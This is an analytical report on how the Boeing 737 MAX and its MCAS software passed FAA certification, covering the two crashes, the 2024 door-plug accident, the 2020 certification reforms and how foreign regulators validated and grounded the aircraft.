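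### Is it "self-certification"?

Critics often say that Boeing certified its own aircraft. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the company as "effectively auditing its own design". Figures on delegation seem to support this criticism. The Inspector General found that in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

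The phrase misstates the law. The FAA decides what to delegate, can keep or take back any finding, and issues the certificate itself. FAA pilots also took part in the MAX's flight tests. Two senior Republicans on the House committee stressed in a joint statement that the FAA had followed its certification process, although they agreed that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be reexamined (Air Freight News, *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement*, 2020).

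The percentage of tasks delegated doesn't show whether the FAA delegated too much, because it counts a routine task the same as a critical one. If the 12 tasks that the FAA kept on the MAX had included everything new and dangerous, it could have delegated the other 79 with little risk. But the FAA can choose the right tasks only if it understands the design, and it learns about the design largely from the applicant. The international panel found that the FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, and later delegated them to Boeing. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough. A fairer description than self-certification would be that the FAA kept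 the power to check the work but often lacked the people and information to use it.

Circular reliance, with the FAA trusting Boeing's unit and the unit trusting the FAA to catch its mistakes, does not fully explain this, because records from before the crashes show that some people on both sides lacked that trust. The chairman of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, Peter DeFazio, did say at a December 2019 hearing, printed in the committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that the FAA had trusted Boeing's information without properly verifying it. But in February 2016 a Boeing unit member complained in an internal email that, because Boeing's technical groups described their plans at such different levels of detail, there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)". A year later, unions representing FAA staff warned the FAA that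 its plans assumed Boeing's unit would make correct findings without a "second set of eyes", and that this contradicted its experience with Boeing.

FAA managers had heard such warnings, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that they sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Those two decisions fit the committee's own diagnosis, regulatory capture, better than circular reliance, because the managers sided with Boeing after hearing the specialists' objections, rather than failing to check because someone else was checking.

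## How the 737 MAX's flight-control software passed certification

At least 18 FAA officials recommended against the 737 MAX's rudder-cable design before their managers accepted it. No comparable dispute has come to light over the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software involved in both crashes, and the FAA engineers best placed to object did not know how powerful it had become.

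Three official inquiries tried to establish why. The international panel reported in October 2019. The DOT Office of Inspector General published a timeline of the certification in June 2020 and its conclusions, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the longest and harshest account and draws heavily on Boeing's internal emails.

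### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. An industry analyst whom the committee cites put the cost of a completely new aircraft at about $10 billion in 2011, compared with about $3 billion for fitting new engines to the existing 737. Boeing chose the new engines, which were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, making the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions.

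Boeing wrote MCAS to deal with this. The software used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor on the fuselage indicated a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail that pitches the aircraft up or down. It did this without the pilots' input or approval.

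According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing indicated early in development that MCAS would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play down anything new in the cockpit. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it had to give Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

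In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 system that also adjusts the stabilizer. According to the meeting's minutes, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of Boeing's ODA unit, whose job was to act for the FAA, also agreed to this description. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the discussion.

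Boeing chose to describe MCAS as a change to speed trim for the effect this would have on the regulator, and it seems to have worked. The description wasn't plainly false, since the two systems move the same surface. The Inspector General found that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA because Boeing had presented it this way, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). FAA staff concentrated on features they thought riskier, including the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

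### One sensor and four seconds

The MAX has an angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing unit member asked whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Boeing kept the design. Its engineers expected pilots to notice and correct the error if a failed sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down.

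That expectation also determined how Boeing classified the failure. Aircraft designers classify failures by their worst likely effect. As a rough guide, a "major" failure may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion, and no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, the least serious of the three, because it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020).

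A simple formula shows how much depended on the pilots. If *q* is the chance per flight hour of a false sensor reading that sets off MCAS, and *r* is the share of crews who fail to recover, then

crashes per flight hour = *q* × *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is one in 100,000. If every crew recovers, the single sensor does no harm. If one crew in a hundred fails to recover, there is on average one crash every 10 million flight hours, a hundred times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet the standard, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to recover.

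If MCAS had acted only when both sensors reported a steep angle, and the sensors failed independently, the chance of both being wrong in the same hour would be one in 10 billion. The design would then have met the standard even if no crew ever recovered. (A mistake that affected both sensors, such as faulty maintenance, would make this figure too optimistic.)

The four-second assumption came from federal guidance, but Boeing had evidence that it might be wrong. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's hazard assessments also treated a reaction time of more than 10 seconds as potentially catastrophic.

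The test pilot's slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, because one would expect a test pilot to react quickly, though a single result doesn't establish how airline crews would perform on average. Boeing's engineers evidently thought the result important, because they included it in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. At least four unit members knew of it, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them informed the FAA. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of giving the FAA these documents and was not required to.

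An FAA engineer could not easily have discovered the problem from Boeing's official paperwork. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* that Boeing's safety assessment left out its assumptions about how pilots would react. The assessment also reached the FAA only a few months before certification. According to The Nation Thailand, FAA managers told the Inspector General that such late submissions were "not unusual". This may mean that Boeing was no later than usual, but it also means that the FAA routinely had little time to question such analyses before approving an aircraft.

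### The redesign of March 2016

During flight testing, Boeing found that the MAX needed more help from MCAS at low speed to meet the FAA's requirements for behaviour near a stall. In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, approved a redesign that let the software move the stabilizer further at those speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed, although a false reading could now make MCAS push the nose down harder.

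Within hours of the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual that airlines give their pilots. The FAA agreed, and the officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training for pilots moving to the MAX. It estimated that the course would take about two hours, while Boeing had planned for as many as 16.

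AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the increase in the software's authority. FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase, but according to ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*, key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the Inspector General that they did not.

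The FAA had no reliable way to pass this knowledge from one office to another. Gates writes that the agency depended on Boeing to point out significant changes. As the international panel had noted, Boeing presented each change separately. The FAA was also delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, eventually including the MCAS safety documents. If Boeing had revised those documents after the redesign, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA would probably have reviewed them.

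Some unit members saw a problem. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, one of them raised concerns about false sensor readings. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the unit member did not take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but said that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with "a large mistrim", a stabilizer setting that forces the pilot to pull or push constantly to hold the nose level. This happened to the pilots on both fatal flights.

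The findings of the House committee and the Inspector General give the following picture of who knew what before airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017:

| Group | The 2016 redesign | The ten-second simulator test |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved it | Did not know |
| Boeing's unit members | At least one questioned how MCAS behaved in later tests | At least four knew |
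| FAA flight-test staff | Knew | No evidence that they knew |
| FAA certification engineers | Key staff did not know | No evidence that they knew |
| FAA pilot-training staff | Did not know | No evidence that they knew |
| Airline pilots | Mostly unaware that MCAS existed | No evidence that they knew |

Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. None of them reported to him, although he said that in a sense they all worked for him.

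Teal's account describes part of a circular arrangement inside Boeing. He approved the engineers' work because he trusted them, so anyone reassured by his approval was relying on someone who had not examined the system. It is less clear whether the engineers were less careful because Teal would sign off on their work. Teal was also describing his own part in a disaster, and had an obvious interest in saying he had known little.

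### Between the crashes

The day before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They did, and landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches they had used to cut its power.

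The next morning, 29 October 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. By the committee's account, three crews faced a false MCAS activation in airline service, and only one recovered, with help. Three flights are too few to reliably estimate *r*, the share of crews who fail to recover, but they are very hard to reconcile with a design that could tolerate only a tiny share.

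On 6 November 2018 Boeing issued a bulletin telling pilots how to respond if a false reading caused the nose to pitch down. The FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA acknowledged to the committee that it had named MCAS in a draft of the directive and then deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

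In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. In a briefing that month, Boeing told the FAA that it had not tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS, and that it had not redone its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. Boeing had not analysed the case in which one sensor stopped working and the other then gave false readings, because it judged this extremely improbable, although it considered a slow response to it "potentially catastrophic".

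By then the FAA knew about the redesign, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

The estimate was less of an argument for immediate grounding than it now appears. It covered the lifetime of a fleet that Boeing had mostly not yet built, so it implied a fairly small risk over a few months in early 2019. But the aircraft's short record suggested a larger one. The MAX had carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. If crashes continued at that rate, the chance of another within the 4.3 months that actually separated the two would be

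1 − exp(−4.3 ÷ 17) ≈ 22%

The growth of the fleet would raise this 22% estimate of the chance of a second crash, while the new instructions to pilots should have lowered it. One crash is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, so the estimate could easily be several times too high. But even a 5% chance would have been extraordinarily high when US airlines had lost one passenger in about nine years.

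It isn't clear how far the estimate influenced the FAA's leaders. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details. He also said he could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, although emails from January 2019 show him arranging a call about Lion Air with the head of Boeing's ODA unit. Neither the emails nor his testimony establishes whether the call took place.

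In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS, nearly two years after the agency had certified the aircraft. A draft dated 8 February found no breach of the rules but questioned some assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. The FAA never finished the analysis and said that events had overtaken it.

At the end of January, Boeing argued that pilots needed only the lowest of the FAA's five levels of training on MCAS, which consisted of printed material. It maintained that its reasons for leaving the system out of the training manual were still valid and that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". On 1 March the FAA warned that the planned software changes might require a higher level of training. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March,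 after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The two crashes had killed 346 people.

### How much did Boeing conceal?

The House committee describes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. The clearest example is a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software tied the alert to an optional display, so the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the fault in a 2015 test and discovered it in August 2017. A unit member then agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but did not send it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. The manual Boeing gave Lion Air a year after finding the fault described the alert as if it worked.

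This was concealment in the ordinary sense, because Boeing knew its customers had been given wrong information and did not correct it. Collins Aerospace, which supplied the software, mistakenly believed that Boeing had told the airlines, a small, well-documented example of one party relying on another to pass on a warning. But FAA rules did not require the alert, although every aircraft had to have a working one once it was part of the approved design. No one has established that the alert would have saved either flight.

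The evidence on whether Boeing concealed information about MCAS is more mixed. The 2013 minutes show that Boeing employees chose a description of the system partly to limit the FAA's attention. Boeing also did not disclose the simulator result, though it says no rule required it to. It openly asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, so the officials who agreed knew the system existed, but they did not know that Boeing had just made it more powerful. FAA flight-test staff did know, which is hard to reconcile with a company-wide plan to keep the redesign secret from the regulator.

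Forkner's messages are the best evidence of motive. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. That December he boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of such training. The Los Angeles Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Boeing talked Lion Air out of simulator training the airline had wanted.

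In 2021 US prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, alleging that he had deceived the FAA's training staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal does not contradict the Inspector General's finding that the training staff lacked the facts, because the jury decided only whether prosecutors had proved a crime by Forkner beyond reasonable doubt. But the verdict makes it harder to treat the omission as the work of a single dishonest employee.

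The Inspector General put more weight on procedure. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the 2021 report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, so a company can leave out the most important fact about its software without breaking a rule.

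Boeing said it had cooperated with the Inspector General's investigation, was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made "robust improvements" to the flight-control system. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, blamed "a lack of effective communication" between the agency and Boeing. It said the FAA did not fully understand the scope of the changes to MCAS or their possible effect on safety. This account is accurate, but it makes both sides sound equally responsible for the lack of communication. Boeing had the information, and FAA certification engineers could hardly ask about a redesign they did not know about. The FAA was responsible for a different part of the failure, because some of its own staff did know about the redesign.

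### Was it circular reliance?

The evidence fits one-sided reliance better than a circular arrangement in which the FAA and Boeing each relied on the other. The FAA's certification engineers relied on Boeing to identify important changes and gave MCAS little attention, but Boeing did not tell the agency enough. Boeing's employees knew that they had not sent the FAA documents on the redesign, so they had no good reason to think that the FAA had analysed it. A month before the redesign, one unit member had written that he had no confidence the FAA understood what it was accepting.

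FAA flight-test staff who knew of the redesign may have assumed that the certification engineers knew too, while those engineers assumed that anyone who learned of an important change would tell them. The division of knowledge is consistent with this, but the published findings include no messages showing what the flight-test staff believed. They may simply not have thought the change was important.

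Investigators also had trouble getting evidence from the FAA. The House committee found that the FAA was slow to produce records and apparently did not produce all of them, and the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review. Accounts of what FAA staff believed are therefore less certain than accounts based on Boeing's emails.

Boeing's designers relied most heavily on the pilots. They accepted a single sensor for MCAS because they expected the crew to correct the sensor's errors. The company then removed MCAS from the manual, which weakened the safeguard its designers were counting on. The reliance was not circular, because most pilots did not know MCAS existed and so were not trusting anyone else to check it.

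Mistakes shared by Boeing and the FAA explain much of the rest. Both assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Both also failed to treat MCAS as a safety-critical system, as Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, acknowledged to Congress in May 2019. Regulatory capture, the committee's preferred explanation, has less support here than in the rudder-cable case. The deleted reference to MCAS and the decision not to ground the aircraft could reflect capture, but they could also reflect an honest belief that new instructions would be enough until Boeing finished the software.

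The unfinished review of early 2019 suggests that having the FAA do more of the work itself would not have been enough. FAA staff were reviewing MCAS after a crash and had a complete picture of it, including the 2016 redesign, but they still concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules. The House committee took the two crashes of "a compliant airplane" in less than five months as proof that the rules were flawed. An FAA engineer examining MCAS in 2016 might well have approved it too, unless someone had used a simulator to time how long ordinary airline pilots took to respond to a false sensor reading.

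## Aircraft certification after the crashes, in the United States and abroad

In November 2020 the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, and a month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept the ODA programme but gave the FAA more control over unit members and more information about what they approve.

### What the 2020 Act changed

The FAA must now approve unit members itself and appoint safety advisers who communicate with them throughout a certification, according to the House committee's summary in AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. This restores some of the contact that individual designees once had with the FAA. The law, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also lets the FAA authorise a company to use a new member for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application, if the company has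 suitable safeguards.

It is now illegal to put undue pressure on unit members or to give them work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* reports that supervisors who do so can face civil penalties. But the company still pays the unit members.

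Two other provisions relate directly to MCAS. Section 105 requires a manufacturer to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, explain how the system might fail, and report later changes to it. Section 106 bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical system until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

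The disclosure rule would probably have made the most difference to the MAX, because the FAA's key certification engineers did not know about the 2016 redesign. The review of assumptions might have achieved less, because the four-second assumption matched federal guidance and an FAA engineer might have accepted it anyway. The Act also required the FAA to review and update its guidance on human factors, without which section 106 would not have done much good.

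The 2020 Act also struck out an instruction Congress had given the FAA in a law enacted in October 2018, a few weeks before the Lion Air crash, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile. The FAA had been required to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's ODA manual, with some exceptions.

### The expert panel

The Act required a panel of outside experts to review the safety culture and ODA units of companies that make large airliners. The panel reported in February 2024 and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024).

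Koenig (2024) reports that the panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety. Employees who check the company's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to safety training and procedures had confused people. Aviation News Online's *FAA panel condemns Boeing safety culture* reports that the panel called Boeing's implementation of its safety culture "inadequate and confusing".

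Unit members were among those who had doubts about Boeing's reporting systems, according to pslhub's summary (2024). In its full report, which the FAA published, the panel gave Boeing some credit for reorganising the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere. But it thought managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs.

Like Boeing's 2016 survey of its unit members, this is better evidence of what employees feared than of what happened to their findings. It does suggest that the fear persisted three years after a law banned interference. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

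### The missing bolts

Boeing had another accident before the panel reported. On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a piece of its fuselage blew out at about 14,800 feet. The aircraft was a 737-9, one of the larger MAX models. The two seats closest to the hole were empty, and the crew landed safely. Eight people had minor injuries.

The missing piece was a door plug, which fills an opening for an extra emergency exit on aircraft that don't need one. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upward and coming free. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), reconstructs how this happened.

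In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required them to create a "removal record", which would have listed the work needed to restore the plug and required a quality inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. On the evening of 19 September, when none of the door specialists was on shift, somebody closed the plug without its bolts. A photograph that employees exchanged that evening while discussing the cabin interior shows empty holes in the three visible bolt positions.

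The next day, a Boeing inspector signed off a step called "OK to Install Blankets", which covered the insulation around the repair. She told investigators that she had checked that the steps for the rivet repair had signatures, but had not looked at the aircraft. When she signed, wall panels already covered the plug. Boeing later concluded that signing off the step without repeating its inspections went against training.

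Alaska Airlines received the aircraft on 31 October. Over 154 flights, the plug moved gradually upward by fractions of an inch until it came free.

The inspector had only the paperwork to go on, and the removal record that should have prompted Boeing to inspect the door plug was missing. The NTSB never identified who opened or closed the plug, so nobody knows whether that person assumed a door specialist would return to install the bolts.

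Inexperience made the mistake more likely. One of the 24 people on the door team had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and believed he was the only one proficient in all the types, but he was on leave on both days. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than 10 years' experience had fallen from nearly 50% to 25–30% in a decade. The instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long and listed more situations that did not require a record than situations that did.

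### What FAA surveillance missed

Boeing had revised those instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often because somebody had found that workers weren't following them. From 2018 to 2023 the FAA handled 16 compliance problems involving the instructions. Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

In the 12 months to September 2023, FAA inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged breaches, but they did not specifically mention the instructions for removing parts in any of the 68. The NTSB blamed the FAA's planning and records systems, which did not connect individual problems with the process that kept producing them. The inspectors it interviewed did not know how the FAA's risk-scoring tool selected what they should inspect. The FAA also normally destroyed enforcement records after five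 years.

Inspecting more finished aircraft would have been a poor way to find the missing bolts. After the accident, airlines checked the door plugs on 169 other 737-9s and found all the bolts in place. If FAA inspectors had removed the wall panels from a random tenth of the fleet, they would have had a 10% chance of finding the one faulty aircraft. The 16 earlier problems were a much better clue, because they showed that workers repeatedly removed parts without proper paperwork.

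The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, called the FAA "the absolute last barrier of defense" and asked where the agency had been, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

Circular reliance explains only part of this. The FAA depended on Boeing to correct its own process, but the agency already knew the process was unreliable. The FAA's failure was closer to poor record-keeping and weak follow-up than to misplaced trust.

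### Was the accident a failure of the reform?

The accident says little about the Act's new rules on design approval. The approved design included four bolts, and the plug stays in place when they are fitted. Boeing built an aircraft that did not match the design. Checks on production are supposed to prevent that, and they have a separate legal basis from the type certificate. (A better design would still have helped. After the accident, Boeing and its supplier developed an extra retention device that prevents workers from installing the wall panel unless the device is engaged.)

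One part of the Act did apply to the factory. It required manufacturers to adopt a safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. But the FAA's rule took effect only in May 2024 and gave most companies three years to comply. Boeing already had a voluntary system, which it had agreed to create in its 2015 settlement with the FAA. Boeing had started a review of part removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the bolts went missing. None of 15 production workers, managers and contractors interviewed after the accident could explain what a safety management system was. The FAA had not yet trained most of its inspectors at Boeing to oversee one.

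The accident is therefore evidence that the reform was slow, though not that safety management systems don't work.

The Alaska Airlines case weakens the argument that ending delegation solves the problem. In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, as AVweb's *FAA Takes Over All New MAX Airworthiness Certifications* reported. An aircraft receives this certificate when it is found to match its approved design and be safe to fly. The FAA was still issuing the certificates for every new MAX in 2024, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), so FAA staff, not Boeing's, must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. They did so at the end of production, when the wall panels already hid the bolt holes.

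### Boeing gets its authority back

In January 2024 the FAA barred Boeing from expanding MAX production, as AirInsight's *FAA clears approved MAX 9s to fly again* reported. The agency capped output at 38 aircraft a month and later allowed it to rise, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). The FAA also sent more inspectors to Renton. It said an audit there found breaches in process control, parts handling and product control.

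A production limit gives a manufacturer a financial reason to fix its factory, because it must satisfy the regulator before it can build and sell more aircraft. The limit also reduces the pressure to hurry, but someone still has to check whether the bolts are in place.

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and the FAA renewed it in May 2025 for three years. The FAA had stopped Boeing from certifying individual 787s in 2022 because of production problems. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787 (AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*). On 20 July 2026, the FAA restored Boeing's full authority to issue the certificates for both models, after an eight-month review found that the two sets of inspections had comparable results (AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

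Alternating weeks was a sensible test because the FAA and Boeing inspected aircraft from the same factory. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they should have reported fewer problems. The test was weaker for rare faults. At 38 aircraft a month, eight months of production is about 300 MAXs, or 150 for each side. If one aircraft in 170 has a dangerous fault, there is a 41% chance that a batch of 150 contains none. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and may have been more careful than usual.

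The FAA's main argument for returning the authority, as it explained in 2025, is that its inspectors can spend the time watching critical stages of assembly. The door-plug accident supports this. An inspector on the factory floor in September 2023 might have noticed an open plug with no removal record, which an inspector of the finished aircraft could not have seen. The argument depends on whether the FAA uses the time that way and can recognise recurring problems. When the Department of Transportation's Inspector General criticised the same weaknesses in October 2024, the FAA gave target dates as late as March 2028 for its remedies.

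### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, in 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade*). The largest, the 737-10, followed in October 2026, five years after its first flight. According to Boeing, certifying the 737-10 took nearly 1,000 test flights, more than 2,000 flight hours and tens of thousands of pages of documents.

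Boeing and AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* both describe the 737-10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, including the new safety assessments and human-factors evaluations. However, the Act originally barred the FAA from certifying the aircraft after December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Neither the 737-7 nor the 737-10 was ready in time, and Congress lifted the requirement for both.

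In exchange, Congress required the whole MAX family to have a system that detects false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall or overspeed warnings. Congress counted the deadlines from the 737-10's certification, so delays to that model also delayed these improvements to aircraft that were already carrying passengers. New aircraft must have both by October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash. The FAA had already made Boeing change MCAS before the MAX returned to service, so the fleet isn't flying with the original fault in the meantime.

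The Canadian airline WestJet is due to receive the first 737-10 in early 2027 if Canada's regulator also approves the aircraft, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

### How one country accepts another's certificate

An American type certificate is not automatically valid in Canada or Europe. Before an airline there can register a new model, its own regulator has to accept the design, a step called validation. The main aircraft-making countries have bilateral agreements that set out how much of each other's certification work they will accept.

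Under the agreement between the United States and the European Union, in force since 2011, Boeing applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) through the FAA. Boeing and the FAA brief EASA's specialists on the design. EASA then chooses which parts to review itself, such as new technology, features covered by different European rules and systems that have caused trouble before. It accepts the FAA's findings on everything else. The FAA may also check compliance with European rules on EASA's behalf. EASA then issues its own certificate. The same procedure works in reverse when Airbus sells aircraft in the United States.

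The second regulator is therefore meant to examine only selected parts of the design, and it learns what is new or critical mostly from the manufacturer and the first regulator. Because Boeing described MCAS as a change to an existing system, both the FAA and foreign regulators were less likely to examine it closely.

EASA approved the MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. EASA had examined some of the flight controls itself, but it did not examine MCAS as closely. According to an EASA note on the certification, in some conditions pilots could not fully adjust the stabilizer with the switches on the control column and might have to turn a wheel by hand. EASA accepted this because training was supposed to explain it.

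Canada validated the MAX in June 2017. Canadian officials later said that their test pilots had asked about its behaviour near a stall, but they had incomplete information about MCAS. Brazil evaluated pilot training itself and reportedly included MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn, although the FAA had agreed to leave the system out of the manual. China also issued its own approval. Little is public about how much of the design its regulator examined, so its later decision to ground the aircraft does not show that its review was more thorough.

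Boeing understood how useful the FAA's approval was abroad. In November 2016, Boeing's Mark Forkner emailed an FAA official that he would be travelling to simulator trials and "jedi-mind tricking regulators into accepting the training that I got accepted by FAA". Once the FAA had agreed that pilots needed little training, a foreign regulator that wanted more had to explain why it disagreed with the regulator of the country where the aircraft was designed.

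Reliance between aviation regulators was mostly one-way. Foreign regulators accepted the FAA's findings on MCAS, but there is no good evidence that the FAA examined MCAS less closely because it expected European or Canadian regulators to examine it too. The foreign approvals could still give airlines the false impression that several authorities had checked the software.

### Who grounded the MAX first

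China was the first country to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Its regulator pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. Indonesia followed the same day. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and then EASA acted on 12 March. That evening, the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite data that showed similar flight paths in the two accidents. The United States followed a few hours later, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

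The countries that grounded the aircraft first had no better technical evidence than the FAA, but they required less of it before acting. The FAA wanted data showing a common cause before it grounded the fleet, while China thought two similar crashes in five months were enough. Politics may also have played some part, since China was in a trade dispute with the United States and had no comparable stake in Boeing's reputation.

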